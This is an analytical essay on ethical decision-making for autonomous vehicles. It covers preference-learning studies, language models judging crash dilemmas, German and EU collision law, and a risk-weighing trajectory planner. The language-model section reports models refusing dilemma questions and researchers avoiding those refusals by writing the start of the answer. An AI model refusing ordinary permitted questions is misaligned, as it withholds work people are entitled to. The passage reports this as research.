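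The comparison is weaker for causing harm. A patient who doesn't get the kidney may die of a disease, whereas a vehicle kills the person it hits. Choosing between two patients also lacks the contrast between acting and not acting that produces omission bias. A vehicle's sensors can't detect dependents or a criminal record, and a crash involves probabilities of harm that the kidney profiles mostly leave out. We therefore can't infer anything about traffic from the particular thresholds. But the interviews give researchers a good reason to look for similar rules in traffic decisions before assuming that each feature of a victim has a fixed weight.

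### The same question on another day

A model trained on people's answers also assumes that they would give the same answers again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and facts in a new order. The two studies had 19 and 52 usable participants.

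People hardly ever changed their answers in comparisons where nearly everybody agreed. In the larger study's three controversial comparisons, they gave an answer other than their own most common one 12 to 14 percent of the time on average. Only 5 of the 52 participants were consistent in all six comparisons.

These percentages understate the problem for a survey that asks each question once. If a person gives their usual answer to a question with probability s, two of their answers to it differ with probability 2s(1 − s). With variation between participants taken into account, a second answer had about a 17 to 20 percent chance of contradicting the first.

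People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice (13.7 against 9.1 seconds in one comparison), so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. They changed their answers more often when their fitted scores for the two patients were close. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this is a problem for model builders, because close cases reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

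The researchers warn that results for vehicles might be very different, but they cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants switched between approving and rejecting the sacrifice.

A larger study had similar results. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. The patients in this study differed in up to eight facts, and participants changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. More than 1,400 people had started the study. If those who stayed were more careful than those who left, the true rates are higher.

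The changes also made answers harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one. In three of four tests, the least consistent group's errors also grew with the distance between the training questions and the test questions.

### Error, indifference or a change of mind

Suppose one person answers A, A, A, B, B, B over six sessions, and another answers A, B, B, A, B, A. Both gave each answer half of the time, so they get the same score on a measure of consistency. The first person seems to have changed their mind, so a designer should probably use only their later answers. The second may be guessing or may have no preference between the patients.

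In the 404-person study, two groups that made up about half of the participants tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, or may have worked out which facts they really cared about. The choices fit both explanations, but the earlier answers are better evidence of people's views if they were tired, and the later ones are better if they had learned something.

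Comparing answers within a session with answers between sessions would help distinguish changes of opinion from mistakes and indifference, and the study showed each repeated comparison twice per session. Someone who contradicts themselves within minutes has probably made a mistake or doesn't mind which patient gets the kidney. But four interviewees changed their opinions within a single conversation, which weakens this test. Asking people for their reasons could help, and the researchers recommend it, but being asked can itself change a person's view.

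A person who is indifferent between two patients can choose at random without being inconsistent, but Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients are not indifferent to the result.

### Wavering, disagreement and moral doubt

The logistic choice rule can predict the same probability, say 53 percent, whether everybody is torn or the population is split into two firm camps of almost equal size. A designer needs to know which is the case, because people who are torn may accept either decision, while in a divided population either decision overrides about half of the people.

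Boerstler and colleagues asked people the same questions more than once, which makes it possible to separate disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's answers. In one comparison, 52.9 percent of all answers favoured patient A. Two answers from the same person differed about 19 percent of the time, while two answers from different people would have differed about 50 percent of the time. Most of the split therefore came from disagreement between people.

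In the larger study's model-based analysis, however, models trained on separate sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of all possible choices, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4 percent. The researchers found the small gap surprising, but the comparison is uneven because each single-session model learned from only about 60 answers, while the models of different people learned from all their sessions. Even for a simulated person who followed one rule perfectly, models of separate sessions agreed only 88.6 percent of the time. The small amount of data could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between models of a real person's separate sessions.

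Doubt about which moral theory is right would remain even if everyone agreed and never changed their minds, because a whole population can be consistently mistaken. Mbrice and colleagues designed a utilitarian version of their learned ethical module for vehicles, which minimises casualties, and a Kantian version, which forbids using a person as a means whatever the outcome. Building both shows where the theories conflict, but preference data cannot determine which one a vehicle should follow.

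Averaging the theories doesn't solve the problem either. A designer who is 70 percent confident in the utilitarian version and 30 percent in the Kantian one still has to decide how many lives a violation of the Kantian rule is worth, and on the Kantian view no such number exists because the rule is a hard constraint.

### Language models on crash dilemmas

Large language models are the most flexible learners that researchers have tried on these dilemmas. They learn from enormous amounts of text rather than a set of moral choices. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) began this work with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) extended it to many more models.

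In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) reported on 75 model configurations in January 2026. Most of these models dated from 2024 and 2025. They each answered 5,000 or 10,000 crash dilemmas that varied nine factors, such as age, species and legality. Takemoto calculated the average effect of each factor on a model's choices and compared the nine effects with those of the website's visitors:

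D = √(sum, over the nine factors, of (model's effect − visitors' effect)²)

Larger models were closer to the visitors, but the distance D shrank slowly with size. A model ten times as large had a D about 21 percent smaller, so halving D takes a model roughly a thousand times as large. Size explained half of the variation. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, also reduced the distance, but less for larger models. Based on the fitted coefficients, the reduction was about 30 percent for a model with a billion parameters, 9 percent for one with 100 billion, and almost zero for one with a trillion.

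D is a poor measure of moral judgment. It compares nine averages, so a model could match all of them and still misjudge the case of the boy who crosses on red with an adult. The visitors' averages also include preferences for fit and high-status people, which many of those who later used the site's sliders did not endorse. A model that ignored status would score worse. Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has shown that a smaller distance means better judgment in practice, and that the visitors came mostly from Western countries.

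He also found that the scores of large models varied less, and took this as a sign of more reliable judgment. But the variation was between different models, so it doesn't show that any one of them would give the same answer twice.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3, in 107 languages. Very few matched human preferences well overall. Agreement varied between languages, though the researchers found no strong evidence that it was worse in less widely used ones. The models were also biased towards the word "swerving" over "keeping going", so the researchers presented the two victims as a plain list, in both orders.

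*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 changed their decisions when the prompt assigned them a persona. The persona's political orientation had the largest effect. Such a model doesn't have a single set of moral values to compare with people's, because its answers depend partly on the prompt.

Researchers also have to decide what to do when a language model refuses to choose. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused Moral Machine dilemmas at first. Jin and colleagues avoided refusals by writing the start of the answer, so the model only had to name who should be saved.

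*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, published in March 2026, shows how much the treatment of refusals can affect results. Of 1,000 answers from GPT-4o to a trolley question, 303 were classed as yes under strict criteria, 207 as no, 54 as uncommitted and 436 as not answered. The model favoured pulling the lever in 30 percent of all answers, or 59 percent of the yes-or-no answers. Looser criteria put 299 of the unanswered cases in the uncommitted group.

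When models do choose, they seem to express less uncertainty than people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several models kidney allocation choices with an option similar to a coin flip. The models rarely took that option, and their priorities differed sharply from people's. Further training on a few examples often reduced both problems, which suggests that the overconfidence is not inherent to the technology.

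Results for newer models are sparser. In May 2026, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* reported that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all judged it permissible, with the highest possible confidence, to divert a trolley from five people onto one. In Awad and colleagues' survey of 42 countries, 81 percent of visitors would have diverted the trolley. The models' agreement with the majority on this easy case is little evidence that they would also agree on choices between a child and an adult.

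### What a regulator could read

A linear model is the easiest of these models to inspect, but its weights may mislead a regulator. From the weight for dependents, the regulator would conclude that every additional child counts equally, although some people care only whether a patient has any. As Keswani and colleagues write in their interview study, "interpretability by itself does not imply alignment with human decision-making".

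Giving up readability would make sense only for a clear gain in accuracy. There was no such gain in the kidney data, and in the Moral Machine data a model with a long list of named terms matched the network's accuracy. A manufacturer who wants to use an opaque model should have to show that it predicts hard cases better than the best readable one. The model that edits each fact before adding it to the total is a reasonable standard to beat, because its curves show thresholds that can't be seen in a list of weights.

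Language models can explain their answers in words, but this doesn't make the models themselves readable, because the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how it reached the answer. GPT-5.5 labelled its trolley judgment utilitarian, yet part of its explanation was that the one worker isn't used as a means, which is a Kantian consideration.

A regulator could instead test a language model from the outside with thousands of scenarios, as Takemoto did. The manufacturer would have to keep the model's version, prompt and settings fixed, and the results would hold only for that combination. Speed is another obstacle, since a vehicle about to crash has very little time to respond. Takemoto gave the reasoning models half as many scenarios because they took so long to answer.

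Flexible models, like Agrawal and colleagues' network, are more useful during design. A language model could suggest traffic cases that a simple model gets wrong, but somebody would have to check those cases against human judgments, preferably by asking the same people more than once and recording their reasons.

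## German law on unavoidable collisions

A regulator who can read the values in a model still needs rules about which of them a vehicle may use. German law has such rules for unavoidable collisions. These rules exclude most of the values that researchers have fitted to people's choices between victims, and some of the rules can't be expressed as values.

### Four rules from 2017

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an expert commission on the ethics of automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, car-industry executives and a bishop. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules, and rules 7 and 9 deal with who may come to harm in an unavoidable collision:

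- Human life has top priority, so a vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person.
- A vehicle may not distinguish between people by personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution).
- Nobody may offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injured people "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

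The Ethics Commission put prevention first. Its Rule 5 calls for designs that keep dilemmas from arising, for example by limiting where a vehicle may drive, improving its sensors and brakes, or warning people at risk.

Rule 8 expresses doubt that anyone can program a good answer to a choice between one life and another. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully in Germany, but a court may later decide that, given the circumstances, he isn't culpable. A programmer has to write a general instruction in advance and can't readily turn such a judgment into code. This is a serious problem for values taken from surveys, because a respondent's answer to a crash dilemma doesn't show whether they would permit the killing or only excuse it.

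### The act of 2021 and the EU regulation

The 2017 rules are advice. In 2021 the German parliament made some of them binding through section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. The consolidated text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), includes amendments up to May 2026. It requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions, which read roughly as follows in English:

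- (a) The system's design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system takes account of their importance, and the protection of human life has the highest priority.
- (c) If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system applies no further weighting by personal characteristics.

The act leaves out two of the four rules, the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people. Condition (b) gives priority to human life but not to health. If a vehicle must either bruise a cyclist or kill a horse, rule 7 protects the cyclist, while the act only requires the system to consider how important each interest is. But condition (c) doesn't list the characteristics it covers, so it plausibly extends to occupation and criminal record, which rule 9 doesn't mention.

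Section 1e applies to driverless vehicles operating in an approved area. Cars whose driver must be ready to take over fall under sections 1a and 1b, which have no comparable clause.

The EU's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles are very similar to Germany's. They forbid "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable. The system also may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above the lives of those outside, and it should take the vulnerability of road users into account. Germany accepts an approval under these rules in place of its own permit.

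*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left these clauses unchanged. It lifted a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for automated valet parking. Those systems may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users who are in or enter their path. This requirement is realistic at parking speeds, and a vehicle that meets it never has to choose whom to hit.

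### Which fitted values survive

The Moral Machine model has 20 values, 18 for kinds of people and two for a dog and a cat. Condition (c) requires a single value for all 18 kinds of people. It also requires the Osnabrück obstacle model to give the boy and the man the same value, instead of 2.76 and 2.12. The Osnabrück cluster model would meet the condition because it has one value for all single humans, although the researchers chose it for statistical reasons.

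| Rule | Effect on a fitted table of values |
|---|---|
| Human life before animals and property | Animal and property values may stay, but only to decide between paths that are equally safe for people |
| No weighting by personal features | All human values become one |
| No offsetting of victims | Adding up people may serve, at most, the general aim of injuring fewer |
| Protection of uninvolved people | No value can express it |
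| People outside not ranked below occupants (EU) | Any bonus for occupants has to go |

When a value-of-life model ignores the differences between people, its predictive accuracy on the Moral Machine data falls by roughly nine percentage points. German law evidently isn't designed to reproduce the choices people make when they have to pick a victim.

German law's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics may be close to what people want when a survey lets them choose equal treatment, though the ban's legal justification doesn't depend on surveys. The dispute between Bigman and Gray and the Moral Machine researchers suggests that the ban on distinguishing by gender has broad public support, while the ban on distinguishing by age is more controversial.

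Sütfeld and colleagues expected designers to comply with the law by removing individual factors from a fitted model. This works for factors the law clearly prohibits, but it leaves in other values, such as that of a dog relative to a fence, which nobody has justified either. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* makes this point about proposals to learn from human behaviour and add ethical rules as constraints. If what a machine learns within those constraints includes ethical norms, the designer is still inferring what is right from what people do.

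The Ethics Commission supplies part of the missing justification in the case of animals. It reasons that animals can suffer, so protecting highly developed animals should come before preventing simple property damage if injury to people can be ruled out. A table can express this priority by giving a dog a higher value than a fence.

### Height, wheelchairs and other proxies

A model can still make a forbidden distinction after the attribute behind it is removed from the data. Suppose a designer removes age but keeps height, and the values are the invented ones from earlier, 2.6 for a child and 2.0 for an adult. If nine out of ten short pedestrians are children, a refitted model will give short people a value of about 0.9 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 2.54. This restores nine tenths of the original difference, even though the table no longer has an entry for children.

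If the designer deletes the age term only after fitting the model with both age and height, height keeps just the weight it has by itself. This requires data in which age and height vary separately, such as the Osnabrück trials with a kneeling adult. But participants in those trials spared the kneeling adult more often than the standing one, so height might keep some weight, which would still favour children and people in wheelchairs. It is safest to give no information about people's bodies to the part of the software that chooses between them.

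The EU clause on vulnerability makes that harder. Suppose an impact at a certain speed would kill 20 percent of young adults and 40 percent of elderly people (these figures are also invented). A vehicle that minimises expected deaths will always hit the young adult, so its choice depends on age even though its software assigns no value to age.

The two clauses are compatible if vulnerability refers to the type of road user, not the person's physical condition. The regulation supports this reading, since it gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. But it also lists wheelchair users among the road users a vehicle must detect. An engineer could treat a wheelchair as a type of transport, like a bicycle, but giving wheelchair users a separate value would mean assigning a value based on disability.

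The law allows a vehicle to recognise a child or a wheelchair user so that it can predict their movements or leave them more room. Its ban on distinguishing between people by personal features applies only when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable. An approval authority could check for violations by simulating the same collision twice, changing the person's features but not their position, speed or type of road user. If the vehicle takes a different path, its software distinguishes by personal features, even if its table of values does not include them.

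### How many dogs outweigh a person

Rule 7 gives human life lexical priority over animals, which no finite weights can guarantee in an additive model. If a person has value h and a dog has a positive value d, then n dogs outweigh the person as soon as

n > h / d

With h = 2.0 and d = 0.5, that takes five dogs. Raising h to 1,000 only raises the number to 2,001.

No road will ever have 2,001 dogs on it, so if outcomes were certain, a large enough weight on human life would produce the right decision in every realistic case. Surveys don't supply a weight that large, so the designer would have to impose it.

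The problem still arises when the person is only put at risk. Suppose a vehicle can save a dog from certain death by endangering a person. If the person's life has a value of h = 1,000 and the dog's a value of d = 0.5, the vehicle will save the dog whenever the person's chance of dying is below 0.5 / 1,000, or one in 2,000. To save 100 dogs, it will impose a risk of up to 5 percent.

Strict priority for people has the opposite fault, because the animal's value almost never matters. Almost every manoeuvre changes somebody's risk slightly, so a vehicle would run over a dog to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk to its passengers. The Ethics Commission avoids this by considering animals only where injury to people "can be ruled out". An engineer has to decide how small a risk counts as ruled out, perhaps one in a million. This threshold is also a number, but unlike a weight, it permits the same risk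 to people for one dog as for a hundred.

The software can then compare paths first by harm to people, next by harm to animals, and finally by damage to property. The Ethics Commission pointed out that putting property last could still lead to injuries later, for example if the damage caused an oil spill from a road tanker or cut off a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because the rule was technically feasible and would reduce harm in most cases.

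### A fair chance

Suppose a vehicle must hit one of two people, A and B, whose values are both 2.0. It can spare A for certain, or it can choose at random. An additive model scores the two policies like this:

- spare A for certain: 2.0
- toss a coin: 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.0

The model ranks the lottery and the certain choice equally. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to utilitarian welfare theory in a short comment in 1967. He thought the lottery was strictly better because it gives B "a fair shake" and the certain choice doesn't.

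No change to the values of A and B can produce Diamond's preference. The lottery's score is an average of the scores for sparing A and sparing B, so it can't be higher than both. If tossing the coin caused even slight damage, such as a scratched bumper, the lottery would score lower than at least one of the other two options.

The logistic choice rule does not solve this, because it gives A and B a 50 percent chance each only when their values are equal. With values of 2.6 for a child and 2.0 for an adult, it would run a lottery weighted by age, which German law forbids. A defender of the model could count "B dies after a fair chance" as a less bad outcome than "B dies without one". The arithmetic then works, but the extra value belongs to the procedure rather than to B.

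Neither the 2017 rules nor the act requires a vehicle to choose at random between two equal victims. A vehicle that always stays in its lane in such cases also treats the victims alike, as long as chance determines which of them is in that lane.

### Who created the danger

The protection of uninvolved people is the clearest example of a rule that cannot be expressed by assigning each entity a fixed value. Suppose a man is riding in a vehicle, a woman is walking on the sidewalk, and one of them will die. The rule protects the woman, but if they change places, it protects the man. No fixed pair of values can produce both results, because the woman's value would have to be higher than the man's in the first case and lower in the second.

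A designer can add a term to the model for whether a person is on the sidewalk. To match the rule, this term must be a hard constraint. If it were an ordinary weight, the model would sacrifice people on the sidewalk to save a large enough group on the street, as most drivers in the Osnabrück sidewalk trials did.

The rule is also unclear because the Ethics Commission doesn't define who is involved. Passengers in a vehicle plainly are, but it's less clear whether someone who crosses on red is, since they have broken a traffic rule but create much less danger for others than a car does. The penalty for illegal crossing in the Moral Machine models depends on what people do, not on what kind of people they are, so condition (c) doesn't obviously forbid it, but using it to choose a victim would still conflict with the ban on offsetting.

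In the hardest case, which is the Ethics Commission's own example, a car on a hillside road comes upon several children playing and can avoid them only by going over a cliff, which would kill the driver. The children haven't created the danger, so the car must not sacrifice them. But the Commission also says that nobody may require a car's user to give up his life for others. The car may brake and continue towards the children if "sacrifice" means only redirecting a danger towards somebody, but it has to go over the cliff if "sacrifice" includes failing to turn away. The EU clause doesn't settle the question either, because it forbids ranking people outside the vehicle below its occupants but doesn't require ranking them higher.

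### Counting lives

The ban on offsetting victims goes back to a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court. The court invalidated a power to shoot down hijacked aircraft because sacrificing the innocent people on board would treat them as mere instruments. It also held that people have the same claim to protection however long they have left to live.

The Ethics Commission accepted the judgment but saw a difference between that case and the programming of a vehicle. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, it is at that point in everyone's interest, including the people it later kills. The Commission's report compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people who cannot be identified beforehand.

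The condition of equal benefit is harder to meet than the comparison suggests. Suppose every crash dilemma is a choice between hitting one person and hitting a group of two, and the vehicle is equally likely to be heading for either side. If it always stays in its lane, each person in a dilemma has a 50 percent chance of being hit. If it always spares the group, a person's chance of being hit equals the share of their dilemmas in which they are alone. That share averages one third, so people gain on average, but anyone who is alone in more than half of their dilemmas is worse off. If elderly people tend to walk alone, always sparing the group shifts risk onto them, even though the policy doesn't take age into account.

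A strict reading would therefore rule out almost any program that counts victims. A looser reading would compare a person's total risk with the risk from human drivers, and a safe automated vehicle could pass that test even if it were programmed to spare larger groups.

More people can die if a vehicle ignores how many are at risk on each side. In 100 dilemmas with one person on one side and three on the other, where the vehicle is heading for each side half of the time, always staying in lane kills 50 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 200 people, while always sparing the three kills 100. The Ethics Commission recognised the strength of this argument and wrote that if several lives are already in immediate danger, it seems reasonable to demand the action that kills the fewest people. However, its members couldn't agree and recommended further study.

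The ban on using personal features to decide whom to hit doesn't increase the number of deaths. When a vehicle must hit either a child or an adult, one person dies either way. Sparing the child may save more years of life, but German law excludes that argument because, in the court's view, remaining lifespan doesn't matter.

Rule 9 already leaves room for programming that aims to injure fewer people, and condition (a) of the act, which aims to reduce harm, also favors this. Refusing to count would probably lead to far fewer than 100 extra deaths in 100 collisions, because a vehicle can rarely predict who will die on each path. According to the report, the technology to assess this reliably didn't exist in 2017. This uncertainty weakens the case for counting but doesn't defeat it, because a vehicle that correctly identified the smaller group only 70 percent of the time would still kill 160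 people instead of 200, unless swerving created new dangers.

The protection of uninvolved people needs a different defence. If vehicles could drive onto a sidewalk whenever that saved more people, nobody on a sidewalk could rely on being safe. That seems a good reason to accept some extra deaths in rare collisions. But it doesn't apply when both groups are on the road and equally involved, so refusing to compare the number of deaths is hard to defend in that case.

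The law could treat every death as a wrong without making manufacturers liable for each one. The Ethics Commission compares automated systems to airbags. A death from a faulty airbag is a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect of it to minimise the risk.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The act doesn't rank lives, animals and property, and it has no counterpart to the German clause on personal characteristics.

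International rules are moving towards a similar standard. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that a UN working party adopted a draft in January 2026 requiring vehicles to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers will also need audited safety management and will have to monitor and report on their vehicles' performance on the road (UN News, 2026). A draft regulation on approving such vehicles reached the Secretary-General on 28 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Countries have six months to object, so it can't take effect before early 2027.

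This standard covers much more of a vehicle's behaviour than the German clause does. If a vehicle takes a bend too fast and meets two pedestrians, a careful and competent driver would have slowed down earlier, whoever the pedestrians were. A vehicle could comply with condition (c) and still drive dangerously, although other parts of German law require it to obey traffic rules.

But a fleet that caused half as many deaths as careful human drivers would meet the British standard even if its software always hit the older of two people. The EU regulation guards against both bad driving and preferences between victims, since it combines the ban on personal characteristics with safety targets that take account of data from "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles". Crash statistics can reveal bad driving, but collisions with a real choice between two people are too rare to show a pattern,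 so an authority would have to test the software itself to find a preference.

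## A Munich planning algorithm that weighs risk instead of persons

German law restricts how software may choose between people when a collision is unavoidable, but vehicles are rarely in that position. They much more often decide how fast to approach a crossing or how much room to leave a cyclist. Each of these decisions slightly changes the risk to several people, and Sütfeld and colleagues count them as ethical decisions too. In 2022, researchers in Munich published a planning algorithm for such everyday decisions. It weighs the risk to each road user and assigns no values to kinds of people.

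### Why outcomes stay uncertain

Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a situation in which every path a machine could take ends in a collision. A robot that knows how everything around it will move can check its plans and avoid such situations. Goodall explains that this doesn't work on public roads, even with perfect sensors, because drivers, pedestrians and wild animals behave unpredictably. In his example, an automated vehicle is waiting at a traffic light, with queued cars on all sides, when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The vehicle can only soften the impact, even though it has made no mistake.

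A vehicle therefore has to work with probabilities. Its trajectory planner is the software that compares possible paths several times a second and picks one. A typical choice is between a path with a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a cyclist and a slower path with half that chance.

### The dog and the 5 percent risk

When Sütfeld and colleagues set a dog's almost certain death against a 5 percent risk of injuring a person, they didn't say how bad the injury would be. How a value-of-life model would choose depends heavily on that. Let d be the value of the dog, h the value of a person's life, and s the severity of the injury as a fraction of the loss from a death. If the dog's death is certain, a model that minimises expected loss saves the dog when

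0.05 × s × h < d, which means h / d < 20 / s

| Harm to the person | s (invented) | Ratio h / d at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 20 |
| Serious injury | 0.1 | 200 |
| Bruise | 0.001 | 20,000 |

If a person's life is worth 1,000 times as much as a dog's, the vehicle kills the dog to avoid a 5 percent risk of seriously injuring a person, but accepts a 5 percent risk of bruising a person to save the dog. Faster collisions cause worse injuries, so the same vehicle could save the dog at walking pace but kill it at 50 km/h.

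That seems sensible, but experiments in which a death is certain are a poor way to find the ratio. Nearly everybody spares a person over a dog when one of them is sure to die, whether they think the person is worth 50 dogs or 50,000. Researchers would have to vary the risk and decide whether to ask about one event or a policy. Over 1,000 such choices, always saving the dog saves 1,000 dogs and injures about 50 people, and some people who would accept the risk once may reject the policy.

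Under absolute priority for people, no ratio is high enough, and the rule has even stranger results when the lower good is travel instead of a dog's life. Driving a little slower nearly always reduces somebody's risk a little, so a vehicle that always put safety before travel time would slow down until it stopped. Goodall points out that a car forbidden to harm anyone might never shift into gear, because leaving the driveway carries some risk. Even a less extreme version could backfire. Sütfeld and colleagues expect many owners to switch off an overly cautious system and other drivers to take risks to overtake it. A usable planner therefore has to accept some risk to make progress, as human drivers do whenever they make an unnecessary trip.

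### How the planner works

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that makes this trade explicitly. They work at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in February 2023. At every time step the planner does the following:

1. It generates many possible paths from the vehicle's current position and speed, and calculates the risk that each path imposes on each road user.
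2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk can't be in the highest level.
3. It calculates a cost for every path in the highest level that contains any paths.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then starts again.

The risk to a road user is the probability p of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm H. The algorithm calculates p using a neural network that predicts where each road user will go, as a normal distribution around the most likely path. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out other sources of uncertainty, such as errors in detecting objects or controlling the vehicle.

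The harm estimate starts from the change in speed that each party undergoes. For road users A and B with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions of travel,

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 × v(A) × v(B) × cos α)

The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other, and the masses determine how much each party's velocity changes. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits the back of a cyclist riding at 18 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The relative speed is 32 km/h, so the cyclist's velocity changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. If the cyclist were riding toward the car, the relative speed would be 68 km/h and the cyclist's velocity would change by about 64 km/h.

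A logistic curve then converts the change in speed into harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from a database of American crashes, separately for people in vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. H is the probability of a serious or worse injury (MAIS3+), so p × H is roughly the probability that the road user will be seriously injured. The planner uses the highest value this probability reaches along a path. The harm estimate ignores property damage and personal features such as age and gender, in line with the legal ban on weighing people by such features.

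### The cost of a path

If a path is valid, its cost is the sum of three parts, for risk, comfort and mobility (how quickly the vehicle makes progress). If no valid path exists, only the risk part counts. The risk part combines four principles:

J(risk) = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

- Total risk (J_B) is the average of all road users' risks, (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.
- Equal treatment (J_E) is the average difference in risk between any two road users.
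- Priority for the worst-off (J_M) is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- Responsibility (J_R) is the sum of r × R for all road users, where r is between 0 and 1 and rises with a person's responsibility for the danger. Subtracting this term gives less weight to the risks of responsible people.

The weights w determine how much each principle counts. An invented example shows how the first three can conflict. A vehicle is overtaking a cyclist while a car approaches in the other lane. The vehicle can pass close to the cyclist, with a 1 percent chance of a collision that would do harm of 0.6, or close to the car, with a 0.5 percent chance of a collision that would do harm of 0.8 to the people in both vehicles.

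| Path | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passengers | Risk to oncoming car | J_B | J_E | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 0.006 | 0 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.6 |
| Close to the car | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.8 |

Minimising total risk and minimising the greatest harm both favour passing close to the cyclist, while equal treatment favours passing close to the car. With equal weights, the terms for total risk and equal treatment add up to 0.0060 for the path near the cyclist and 0.0053 for the path near the car, so together they favour the latter. But the greatest harm is hundreds of times larger than these numbers because it isn't multiplied by a probability, and it overrides the other two terms here unless γ is at least 33. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced γ because J_M doesn't include probability, but choosing γ is as much an ethical decision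 as choosing the weights.

If the maximum acceptable risk were 0.001, both ways of overtaking would be invalid before the planner compared them, and the vehicle would have to stay behind the cyclist. The planner may exceed this limit, however, when no better option exists. The limit also applies to each path separately, so it doesn't cap the risk of a whole journey. A hundred manoeuvres at a risk of 0.001 each would give a total risk of serious injury of nearly 10 percent.

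Geisslinger and colleagues leave it to society to set the limit. They suggest using today's human drivers as a first indication, though they expect the public to demand much more safety from automated vehicles.

### Side effects of the formulas

The equality term can favor a path that makes someone less safe and no one safer. Suppose two paths both give a cyclist a risk of 0.004, but the first gives the passengers a risk of 0.001 and the second gives them 0.002. With equal weights, the first two terms add up to 0.0055 for the first path and 0.0050 for the second. Other things being equal, the planner chooses the second path, although it is worse for the passengers and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer can prevent it by giving equality less than half the weight of total risk.

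Averaging also makes the same risk to a pedestrian count for much less against saving time on a crowded street. If one pedestrian faces a risk of 0.01 and nobody else faces any, total risk is 0.005 with two road users in the scene but 0.0002 with fifty. The equality term shrinks by the same factor of 25, while the penalty for a delay stays the same. The worst-off term and the limit on acceptable risk don't shrink, and they may prevent the worst results.

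Geisslinger and colleagues say their planner never aims to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. That is true only if the responsibility term, like total risk, is divided by the number of road users, and the preprint's formula omits this division. With four road users, the printed formula would reward the planner for endangering anyone whose responsibility value r was above 0.25. The omission is probably a slip, because the text says that r = 1 would exactly cancel a person's share of total risk.

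### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner against two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some built to be dangerous. A "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a "standard" planner ignored risk. The ethical planner gave equal weight to all its principles except responsibility, which the test left out because the simulated road users didn't react to the vehicle.

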